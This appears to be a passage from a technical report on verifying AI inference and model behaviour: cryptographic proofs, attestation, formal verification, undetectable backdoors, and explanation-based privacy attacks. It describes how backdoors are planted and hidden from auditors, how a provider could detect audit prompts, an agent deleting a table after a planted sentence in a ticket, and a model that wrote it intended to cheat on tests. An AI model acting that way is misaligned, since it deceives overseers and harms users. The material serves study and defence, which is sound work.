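The same tests suggest that re-running is poor at catching a single altered word. About 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens on the 30-billion-parameter model received the most suspicious score possible. An unaltered answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about one such token, so a checker who found one couldn't tell whether somebody had changed "mild" to "severe" without a bit-for-bit replay.

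### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A cryptographic proof allows a checker without the weights to confirm the result. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It answers a prompt and keeps, or later recomputes, the intermediate values.
3. It expresses the computation as a large set of equations, and computes a proof that some set of weights matching the commitment satisfies them all.
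4. The checker tests the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and an old shortcut lets a checker confirm billions of these calculations without repeating them. To test a claim that A times B equals C, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr.

An outsider can check whether C is the product of matrices A and B by choosing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For example, if A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where a semicolon separates the rows, and r = (1, 10), then Br = (65, 87) and A(Br) = (239, 543). The correct product, C = [19 22; 43 50], also gives Cr = (239, 543). If the 50 is changed to 51, Cr becomes (239, 553) and the check fails. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes over a thousand times less arithmetic than ordinary multiplication. If each entry of r is drawn uniformly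 at random from s possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/s.

Proof systems for language models use similar random checks, but the software derives the random numbers by hashing what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't choose convenient ones. The software also masks the values in the proof so that the checker learns only that the claim is true, which is why cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

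The difficulty is the computation needed to make the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports measurements of one such system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a pass over 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as the plain computation on the same machine. Proving a pass over 2,048 tokens took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long. Song estimates that the most efficient full-proof system needs 71 to 93 times the computing resources of a pass in a fast production setup.

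Karvonen and colleagues repeat a much higher estimate of about 18 days to generate proofs for 2,000 tokens. That estimate is based on proving each token separately, whereas the newer measurements are for proving a long text in one pass.

Memory is another obstacle. *Sable* (2026) describes a prover that runs on a single GPU and handles a model with about 33 GiB of 8-bit weights. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the values it has to prove take up several terabytes, so the prover recomputes them layer by layer instead of storing them all. This keeps peak GPU memory at 72 GiB.

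Rounding causes trouble here as well, because most of these systems prove a whole-number version of the model while the provider serves a floating-point version. The two versions sometimes pick different tokens, and then an honest provider can't prove its own answer. Song points out that these failures also damage secrecy, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden values inside the model, and someone who sends enough queries can learn about those values.

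Gong, Liu and Li (2026) add in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof ties an answer to the weights the provider committed to, not to the advertised model or to any amount of computing. The regulator in the hospital example would therefore have to test the model under the same commitment that the hospital later uses to check its answers. Even then, the proof would only establish which model produced the summary, not whether that model behaves acceptably.

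### Checking only a sample

A provider can avoid most of the work of a full proof by proving only part of the computation. It first commits to all the intermediate values, and the checker then asks to see a few, chosen so that the provider can't predict which. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss the wrong parts with probability (1 − σ)^k. Ten samples miss about once in 1,000 attempts if half the computation is wrong, but about 90% of the time if only 1% is wrong.

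In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) follow random paths backwards from the output to the input and open only the values on them. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Their security argument holds only if models that behave differently also produce clearly different intermediate values.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the checks on the layers where interference is most likely to change the output. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, an answer took 10.2 seconds to generate. The provider's extra work added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) and the check added 12 milliseconds (0.12%). In the paper's tests, the method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for the strongest earlier fingerprint method. It detected a switch to 4-bit weights 90% of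 the time.

The scheme needs a one-time setup that generates public parameters from secret numbers. If those secrets leak, the commitments no longer bind the provider. The checker also needs the model's weights to recompute the selected values, so the method doesn't work for a provider that keeps its weights secret. Baser and colleagues call the method private because the checker doesn't see all the intermediate values.

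Song's design aims to hide the weights. It checks the floating-point computation the provider actually runs, allowing a small rounding error in each sampled block. A prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time to generate a proof for one response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, but checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Song has not yet proved that this fast version hides everything it should.

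Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

Song chose the defaults to catch wholesale cost-cutting, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. The defaults are reasonable for a customer who wants the model she paid for, but they give the hospital little protection if somebody has changed one word of a diagnosis.

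Sampling whole responses works better in that case. A provider could commit to every answer as it goes out and produce proofs only for the few that an auditor picks at random. If proving an answer takes 341 times as much computation as generating it, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about a third to the provider's total computation. The provider couldn't produce a valid proof for an altered answer. If it had altered 1% of its answers, an auditor would expect to pick an altered one after about 100 checks, drawn from about 100,000 answers.

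### Protected hardware

Some processors can set aside memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read, and that the machine's administrators can't read either. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. The program can also hash the weights it loads and include that hash in the attestation.

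The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It sends the prompt only after these checks pass, encrypted so that nothing outside the protected area can read it. This process hides the weights from the customer and the prompt from the provider's staff.

The hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is trustworthy. The program could still copy every prompt to a log. Somebody has to read its source code and use a reproducible build to confirm that the code produces the attested binary.

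Attestation doesn't require anyone to compute a proof, so the only computation beyond ordinary inference is encrypting data that moves in and out of the protected area. However, the provider needs suitable chips. Song notes that attestation ties a service to specific GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium processors.

Attestation also shifts the customer's trust to the chip's manufacturer. It is reliable only if the manufacturer's root keys and firmware are sound and the chip doesn't leak secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. Defenders of attestation reply that manufacturers can patch firmware and revoke exposed keys, and that customers can refuse outdated versions, but these measures help only after someone has discovered the leak.

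### Verification against confidentiality

The methods differ most in who has to be trusted and who gets to see secrets:

| Method | What the checker must trust | What the checker sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a shared seed | Its own copy of the model and the recorded prompts and seeds | Weights, prompts and outputs | One pass over each checked text, on hardware that can hold the model |
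| Full cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Prompt, output and a commitment to the weights | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, 341 times the plain run |
| Sampled check (TensorCommitments) | The one-time setup and the random choice of samples | Weights, prompt, output and selected intermediate values | About 0.1 seconds on top of a 10-second run of a 13-billion-parameter model |
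| Attestation by protected hardware | The manufacturer's keys, firmware and protection against leaks | Hashes of the program and weights | Ordinary inference plus encryption, on supported chips only |

These figures come from models that are small by 2026 standards, so they are a weak guide to the resources needed for proofs for the largest commercial systems.

The severity of the conflict depends on who is checking. A customer who checks her own conversation already knows her prompt, so the only secrets at risk are the provider's weights, system prompt and any hidden reasoning. With an open model, the weights aren't secret either, and re-running the model takes little compute and exposes little information.

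An auditor who samples all customers' traffic reads strangers' conversations. Sending invented prompts instead would protect customers' privacy, but the prompts have to look like real traffic. A provider that recognises them can serve the proper model to the auditor and a cheaper one to everybody else, just as it could with requests at temperature zero.

The auditor could also run his program on protected hardware inside the provider's data centre. The program would compare a random sample of real answers with the approved model and release only the verdict. Rinberg and colleagues suggest protected hardware for their verification server in the most demanding setting, to prevent tampering with the check. The hardware would also keep the prompts and weights hidden from the auditor. Only the sample would have to run on protected chips, so the provider could keep serving customers on any chips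 it liked. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the provider would have to keep the sampled conversations until the check was done.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no copy of their prompts and outputs after processing. Once the provider has deleted a conversation, nobody can re-run it unless the customer supplies it again, along with the seed. Attestation suits these customers better because their software checks the program before sending anything. A provider that relied on proofs would have to finish each proof before deleting the conversation. An auditor couldn't pick the answers months later, so proving only one random answer in 1,000 would save work only if the choice were made within minutes.

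## Can anyone prove that a neural network will behave as required?

Even if a hospital knows which model wrote a patient's summary, it still has to find out whether that model behaves acceptably. Engineers can test the model, certify it statistically or prove something about its behavior, and these methods support very different claims.

Testing shows how the model behaved on the inputs somebody tried. Statistical certification draws inputs at random and uses probability theory to draw conclusions about the rest. An auditor who draws 3,000 samples to look for a rare failure is using this method, but the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves on inputs an attacker would choose. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried.

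*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the drawbacks of three ways to check a neural network's behavior. Testing gives no formal guarantee. Statistical methods can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

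### What exactly is to be proved?

Every proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. For an image classifier f and a photograph x, one could require that no input within distance r changes the label:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x)

Each symbol has an exact meaning, so the claim is either true or false, but it is a modest claim. If the classifier mislabels x, a proof shows only that it mislabels the neighbouring images in the same way. Rain or fog can also change a photograph far more than a small r allows.

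The requirement "the assistant does no harm" is not precise enough to prove. Somebody would first have to define which conversations count, what happens after the user reads the answer, and which consequences are harmful. The workshop's participants described a range of requirements from abstract to concrete, with "avoiding harm" at the abstract end and rules like a speed limit for a self-driving car at the concrete end.

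A requirement can become much narrower when people turn it into a formula, as in a 2025 contest for verification tools. EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when someone asks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of problems based on such questions. The designers generated variants of each sentence, used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all these points. The tool then had to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

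A successful proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it doesn't verify the language model that produced the numbers. It also doesn't show that the chatbot will answer truthfully once the classifier has recognised the question.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to prove a property of a network. It passes a range of inputs through the network and calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value.

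Take a toy loan model with two inputs and two neurons:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score = a − b, and the model approves the loan if the score is above zero

For an applicant with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 7, a is 17, b is 3 and the score is 14, so the model approves. To check whether it would still approve if each input moved by up to r, we compute the ranges step by step:

| | r = 2 | r = 4 |
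|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8 to 12 | 6 to 14 |
| x₂ | 5 to 9 | 3 to 11 |
| a | 13 to 21 | 9 to 25 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 7 | −5 to 11 |
| b | 0 to 7 | 0 to 11 |
| score | 6 to 21 | −2 to 25 |

With r = 2, the score can't fall below 6, which proves that no change of this size leads to a rejection. With r = 4, the lower bound is −2, so the method can't show whether such a change could lead to a rejection.

In fact, the model approves every applicant in the larger range too, since the true minimum is 6. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest a, which needs x₁ = 6, with the largest b, which needs x₁ = 14, and no applicant can have both values of x₁.

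Splitting the range fixes this. If x₁ lies between 6 and 10, a is at least 9 and b is at most 7, so the score is at least 2. If x₁ lies between 10 and 14, a is at least 13 and b is at most 11, so the score is again at least 2. Together the two halves prove the claim for r = 4. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives about a million boxes.

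### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) wraps a neural network classifier f in a new classifier g without looking inside the network. To label an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy image, and repeats this many times. It then returns the label that f produced most often.

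Suppose f returns its favourite label with probability pA, and the runner-up with probability pB. Then g gives the same label for every image within distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

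The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. With two labels, that classifier splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers the favourite label's probability to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). This probability reaches one half, where the label could flip, at d = 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about f beyond the stated probabilities, so it applies to a network of any size.

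Distance here means the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker can change 1,000 pixel values by about 5 steps out of 255 each. But brightening a whole 224 × 224 colour image by a single step, which nobody would notice, changes it by a distance of about 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The certificate is therefore statistical, and they accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a stated radius was wrong. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard test collection, took 110 seconds. For a radius of 0.5, their best classifier gave correct and certified labels for 49% of the photographs, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. A radius of 3 needed more noise, which reduced these figures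 to 12% and 44%.

### What verification tools can handle

The tools in the 2025 contest mostly refine the interval method. The leading ones keep the bounds of each neuron as formulas in the inputs, which avoids much of the pessimism in the loan example, and split the problem only where they must. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
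|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around known variants gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten required relations between the positions of aircraft and the advice |
| Life estimate for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate moves in the right direction, or stays in range, as sensor readings change |
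| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 keeps the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them keep the label |

These sizes are for the networks entered, and a tool could run out of time on any of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. The small vision transformers, which their designers deliberately limited to two or three layers, labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

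The contest also revealed disagreements about what counts as a counterexample. Because of rounding differences, some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one in a million, the number of wrong or unsupported answers from the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, rose from 5 to 17. A careful proof must therefore cover the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

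Speed also matters, because a car can't wait minutes for a proof about each camera frame. *Research on Trustworthy and Secure AI at the RETIS Lab, SSSUP*, by Rossolini, Abbasi and colleagues, describes networks that, while running, estimate the smallest change to an input that would flip its label, so the system can reject doubtful inputs.

None of this work reaches the scale of a modern language model. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGG-16. The workshop report says that strong bounds for language models are difficult to achieve in practice. Even much faster tools would not provide a formula for most of what people want from a chatbot.

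### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Proof would be most useful where the builder may be dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the bank's model to approve any application by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The paper defines the backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

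They give two main constructions, and it is easy to credit one with the strengths of the other.

The first construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's decision. An auditor who can only send queries will not find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. An auditor who can read the weights might notice the extra component, which is not hidden, but still couldn't trigger it.

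The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but it works only in much simpler networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. Each neuron computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The company draws weights that look random but are all aligned with a secret direction. Adding the key to an application then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the cosine's sign and reverses the decision. Telling these weights from random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that newer encryption relies on. A variant for another kind of one-layer network assumes that a different problem is hard.

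Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but cryptographers have tried for years to break the main ones.

### What the theorem means for audits

An audit that finds no problems cannot rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted builder. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that a few rounds of extra training leave it unchanged, so such training may not remove a backdoor.

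The theorem does not imply that most models contain backdoors, or that auditors cannot find poorly hidden ones. Its stronger version does not apply to today's language models, whose builders adjust all the weights over long training runs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden direction would survive such training. Checking the training process would help an auditor, provided the check includes the source of the random numbers.

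The theorem is compatible with methods like interval bounds, which prove that small changes have no effect. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, so it will not certify the backdoored model. But if the verifier is also efficient, it must fail to certify an honest, robust model from the same training procedure almost as often. Otherwise its verdicts could be used to distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

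Researchers are still working out how much power such backdoors give their owners. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an efficient attacker without the key can do better against the 2022 lattice construction than the backdoor's owner can with the key, and claims to offer a far stronger replacement. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the guarantee to modern image networks. In one of its tests, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% in a clean network, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%.

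The outlook is better when the attacker can only poison training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, then a defender who runs the same training on the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Results from experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may not exist before the first attack. The argument also doesn't cover a builder who tampers with the weights or the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

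### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence against backdoors that never tries to detect them, and compares it to washing hands without first looking for germs.

The starting point is an old trick for faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers incorrectly on 15% of inputs, and you need x + y. You pick a random number u and have the program compute (x + u) + (y − u) instead. Each of the three steps has a random input, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 45%. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if someone chose x and y because the program gets them wrong.

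The same idea works for a model if the true answers nearly follow a linear rule. To score an applicant, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the applicant's data and runs the model on them. If the scores are 14 at distance 2 from the applicant and 16 at distance 3, extrapolating to distance 0 gives the applicant a score of 10. The defender repeats this and takes the median, so it never uses the model's answer for the applicant, which the attacker may have rigged.

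Randomized smoothing also queries the model at other points, but only nearby ones. An attacker who knows which applicant matters can corrupt the model's outputs at all the points near that applicant, and smoothing will then consistently return the wrong answer.

The new defence needs a model that is accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a few samples. The correct answers must also follow a rule of a known, simple form, such as a linear rule, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the distribution of inputs must meet certain conditions. The defence also loses precision. In the basic linear version with 100 inputs, the model must be about 2,000 times as precise on most points as the answer the defender wants. Nobody knows a comparable rule for the correct answers to questions in English, so for language models the defence is still only a research direction.

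### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from networks to the effects AI systems have on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches in which a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The case for such a guarantee rests on four premises:

1. People can write a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are unacceptable.
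2. They can build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings, that covers every future effect relevant to the specification.
3. A verifier can prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or put a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.
4. The world model is close enough to reality for the result to hold outside it.

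For the agent that deleted a customer table, all four look achievable. The specification could say that no table loses more than 1% of its rows without an approved backup. The world model would describe what each database command does, which the database's rules already define. The verifier could check each command before it runs, which is much easier than proving how the network that wrote it will behave.

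The usual objection is to the first and last premises. A proof connects three mathematical objects: a system, a specification and a world model. It can't establish that the model matches the world or that the specification captures what people mean by harm. If the model of a hospital leaves out the tired doctor who skims a summary, a patient can die even though the proof is correct. Attackers make this worse because they look for what the model omits.

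The definition from Dalrymple and colleagues already addresses part of this objection, because it doesn't require a complete model of the world, only one detailed enough for the specification and the setting. Where possible, the model should also err on the side of caution by allowing more outcomes than can really happen. A proof that covers all of those outcomes also covers the real ones, just as the interval from −2 to 25 contained every score the loan model could produce. The drawback is also the same, since the verifier will reject some safe actions, and according to the workshop report, an overcautious system can end up less safe.

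Defenders can add that engineers never prove their physics either, yet still build reliable bridges. A written world model at least lets critics read and test its assumptions, and a monitor can stop the system when events contradict the model.

This reply is convincing for databases and for machines with well-understood physics. It is much weaker for a general assistant, which affects the world through people, because nobody has a model that safely overestimates the range of things a person might do after reading a paragraph. Doubts about the model also limit how low a risk engineers can promise. If a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is below one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters, they can only promise that the risk is at most about 1%.

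## What does interpretability make safer, and what does it expose?

Nobody can yet prove that a general assistant will behave acceptably, so people who depend on one want to know why it produces its outputs. But the same information can reveal whose records the model was trained on, or help a competitor copy it.

### Four things called interpretability

People apply the word "interpretability" to models simple enough to read, explanations of single outputs, analyses of a model's internal mechanisms, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the output.

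Regulated firms often prefer models that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum. Such a model is its own explanation, so faithfulness isn't in doubt, but somebody should still test whether staff can predict its output for a new case. The toy loan model from the previous section has only two neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its score is a − b. For positive inputs, the score equals x₂ plus the smaller of x₁ and x₂. A loan officer could calculate the score in her head using this simpler form, but few people would see it in the original formula. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) points out that readable models may be less accurate on complex tasks, where neural networks excel.

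Loan applicants, doctors and developers mostly get an explanation of one output. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. For the applicant with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 7, the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. For an applicant with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 11, it is 1 for both. LIME, a popular alternative, runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as the explanation.

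A checker tests such an explanation by changing the inputs and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Raising the first applicant's x₁ from 10 to 11 leaves her score at 14, as the gradient predicts. Lowering x₁ to 3 reduces her score to 10, so she would be wrong to conclude that x₁ never matters.

Researchers who analyse internal mechanisms try to find which parts of a network cause a behaviour, and they test their account by changing those parts. If neuron b holds the first applicant's score down, switching it off should raise the score from 14 to 17, and it does. In a large model, they instead suppress or strengthen a pattern of activity across many neurons, and finding the right pattern takes most of the effort.

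Many language models produce written reasoning before their final answer. Developers and automated monitors read it to see what a model is about to do. It is easy to read, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes how the model reached the answer. One test is to plant a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete.

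### Spurious cues, audits and planned actions

A model can get the right answer for a bad reason. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME demonstrated this with a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations of its predictions, and only 3 did after the explanations highlighted the snow. Testing accuracy on similar photographs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the snow would have been there too.

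Audits are harder because the builder may want to mislead the auditor. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) describes how a model can be built to recognise LIME's altered copies, which often look unlike real data, and give fair-looking answers to them while still discriminating against real applicants. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) adds that explanations can be less faithful for some groups of people than for others, and that the features LIME ranks as most important can depend on its random sampling. An auditor should therefore run the explanation more than once and check it by changing real applications.

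*AI Forge*, a June 2026 research agenda from DARPA, the US military's research agency, says many current interpretability methods show only that some feature mattered. It calls for "testable causal claims" about which mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. It also warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much.

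"The agent deleted the customer table because of the stranger's sentence in the ticket" is a causal claim that an engineer can test by removing the sentence and replaying the run. If the claim is true, the agent will leave the table alone. "The agent identified a redundant table and simplified the database" reads just as well but doesn't predict what would happen in any other run. DARPA wants testable claims even where investigators can't see inside the model and the failure comes only after a long series of steps.

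Written reasoning can also provide a warning before a model acts. In 2025 OpenAI described a model that, during training, wrote that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. If an agent has access to a database, such a monitor could stop a delete command before it runs.

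### How an explanation reveals who was in the training data

A model's gradients can reveal information about its training records because training tends to make the model more confident in its answers on those records, and a confident answer changes little when the input changes slightly.

Take a model that turns a score into a probability p with the usual S-shaped curve. Its gradient is then p(1 − p) times a fixed set of weights. At p = 0.99, the multiplier is about 0.01, and at p = 0.6 it is 0.24. An attacker can therefore measure the spread of the values in an explanation φ with n entries and average μ,

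Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

and guess that the record was in the training data if the spread is below some threshold. In this example, the spread for the unsure answer is nearly 600 times as large as for the sure one.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on six datasets, always with equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing would be right half the time. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show when the attack has a chance:

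| Dataset | Model's accuracy on training data | On new data | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | No |

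The Hospital and Adult models treated training records and new records almost alike, which gave the attacker little information. The image models treated training images and new images differently, but their gradients varied so much from picture to picture that the variation hid this difference.

Other explanations computed by working backwards through the network leaked about as much as the gradient, or somewhat less. Attacks using LIME and SmoothGrad, two methods that average over altered inputs, did no better than chance. The LIME result is weak evidence because it came from a small test on the Purchase and Texas datasets, in which the plain gradient attack also failed on Purchase.

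Shokri and colleagues didn't see this apparent safety as a strength. If a model has memorised its training records, a faithful explanation should show it, so a method that doesn't may be describing the model badly. They also found that explanations gave an attacker nothing more once the attacker could see the model's probabilities or its loss. Explanations therefore add the most risk when a service publishes only a decision and its explanation.

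Some methods explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. A record often influences its own prediction, so an attacker who submits a training record may see it in the explanation, which confirms that it was in the training data. When Shokri and colleagues displayed the five most influential records, 63% of the training records in the Hospital data appeared in their own explanations, compared with 24% for a set of dog and fish photographs and 21% for the Adult data.

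Unusual people were often more exposed. All the children under ten in the Hospital data appeared among their own top five, although at 0.2% of the data they amounted to only about four records in each training set of 2,000. The pattern didn't hold everywhere. In Adult, 16% of Black people's records appeared, compared with 21% of white people's. [Why models memorise unusual records in the first place belongs with the wider conflicts between defences.]

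### The 2026 tests

Ben Hmida and colleagues repeated the attack on newer image models, and this time it worked, with an accuracy of 59–62% on CIFAR-10 and 71–78% on CIFAR-100. LIME and SmoothGrad leaked information, as did the other explanation methods they tested.

They then built a stronger attack and measured how many members it identified while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. A score of 10% means that, among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the attacker correctly names 1,000 members and falsely names ten people. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

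| Explanation method | Default settings | After hardening | After private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 10.38% | 0.84% | 0.19% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients on a path from a blank image | 4.88% | 0.34% | 0.70% |
| ProtoDash, which shows similar examples from a dataset | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
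| Anchors, which finds features sufficient to fix the decision | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

The default figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical attacker would achieve. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result, and the attacker started with some of the real training records. Without those records, the figure fell to 5.72% for SmoothGrad and 4.6% for LIME. The attack also learned from non-members that came from a different distribution than the members. When both came from the same distribution, it identified at most about 0.5% of members for the seven methods tested. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from recognising an unfamiliar kind of picture rather than a record the model never saw.

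"Hardening" here means choosing safer settings for the method or, if it has none, clipping extreme values, blanking small ones and adding noise. The paper reports that this reduces utility very little, but it measures utility by how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. Since a blank picture would also be perfectly stable, the results don't establish that the hardened explanations are still faithful.

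### What differential privacy does to explanations

The last column of the table comes from models trained with differential privacy. The usual method limits how far each record can move the weights in a training step and then adds random noise. Any explanation computed only from the finished model has the same privacy guarantee, no matter how an attacker analyzes it. ProtoDash can fall outside that guarantee because it takes its examples directly from a dataset.

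The guarantee was also loose. With ε = 8, the bound allows an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members to identify up to e⁸ × 0.1%, or 298%, of members, so it doesn't limit this attacker at all. To guarantee that the attacker identifies no more than about 1% of members, the builder would need an ε of about 2.3, which requires more noise. Even at ε = 8, private training reduced the CIFAR-10 model's performance by 10%.

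Noise can damage the explanations as well. Cresswell cites a 2024 study that found explanations were far less faithful after private training, across many kinds of models and data. A builder can add noise to the explanations themselves, which also protects the person whose case needs explaining, but then the same applicant may get different reasons each time she asks and could reasonably doubt all of them.

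### Explanations as a shortcut to copying

Anyone who can query a model often enough can train an imitation on its answers, and explanations reduce the number of queries needed. Someone who sees only the model's scores has to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. For a CIFAR photograph, which has 3,072 values, that takes 3,073 queries. A service that displays the gradient provides all 3,072 of its components in one reply.

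Two such replies are enough to reconstruct the toy loan model. The gradients for the two applicants were (0, 2) and (1, 1). Neuron b is active for the first applicant and off for the second, so (1, 1) must come from neuron a alone. The difference, (−1, 1), is what neuron b adds, and that gives −(x₁ − x₂). A copier who knows that the network has two neurons of this type and no constant terms now has the whole model. Shokri and colleagues cite work from 2019 that reconstructed models from gradients. Large networks have far too many neurons to do this by hand. For copying a language model, its written reasoning is more useful than gradients.

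### Written reasoning, visible and hidden

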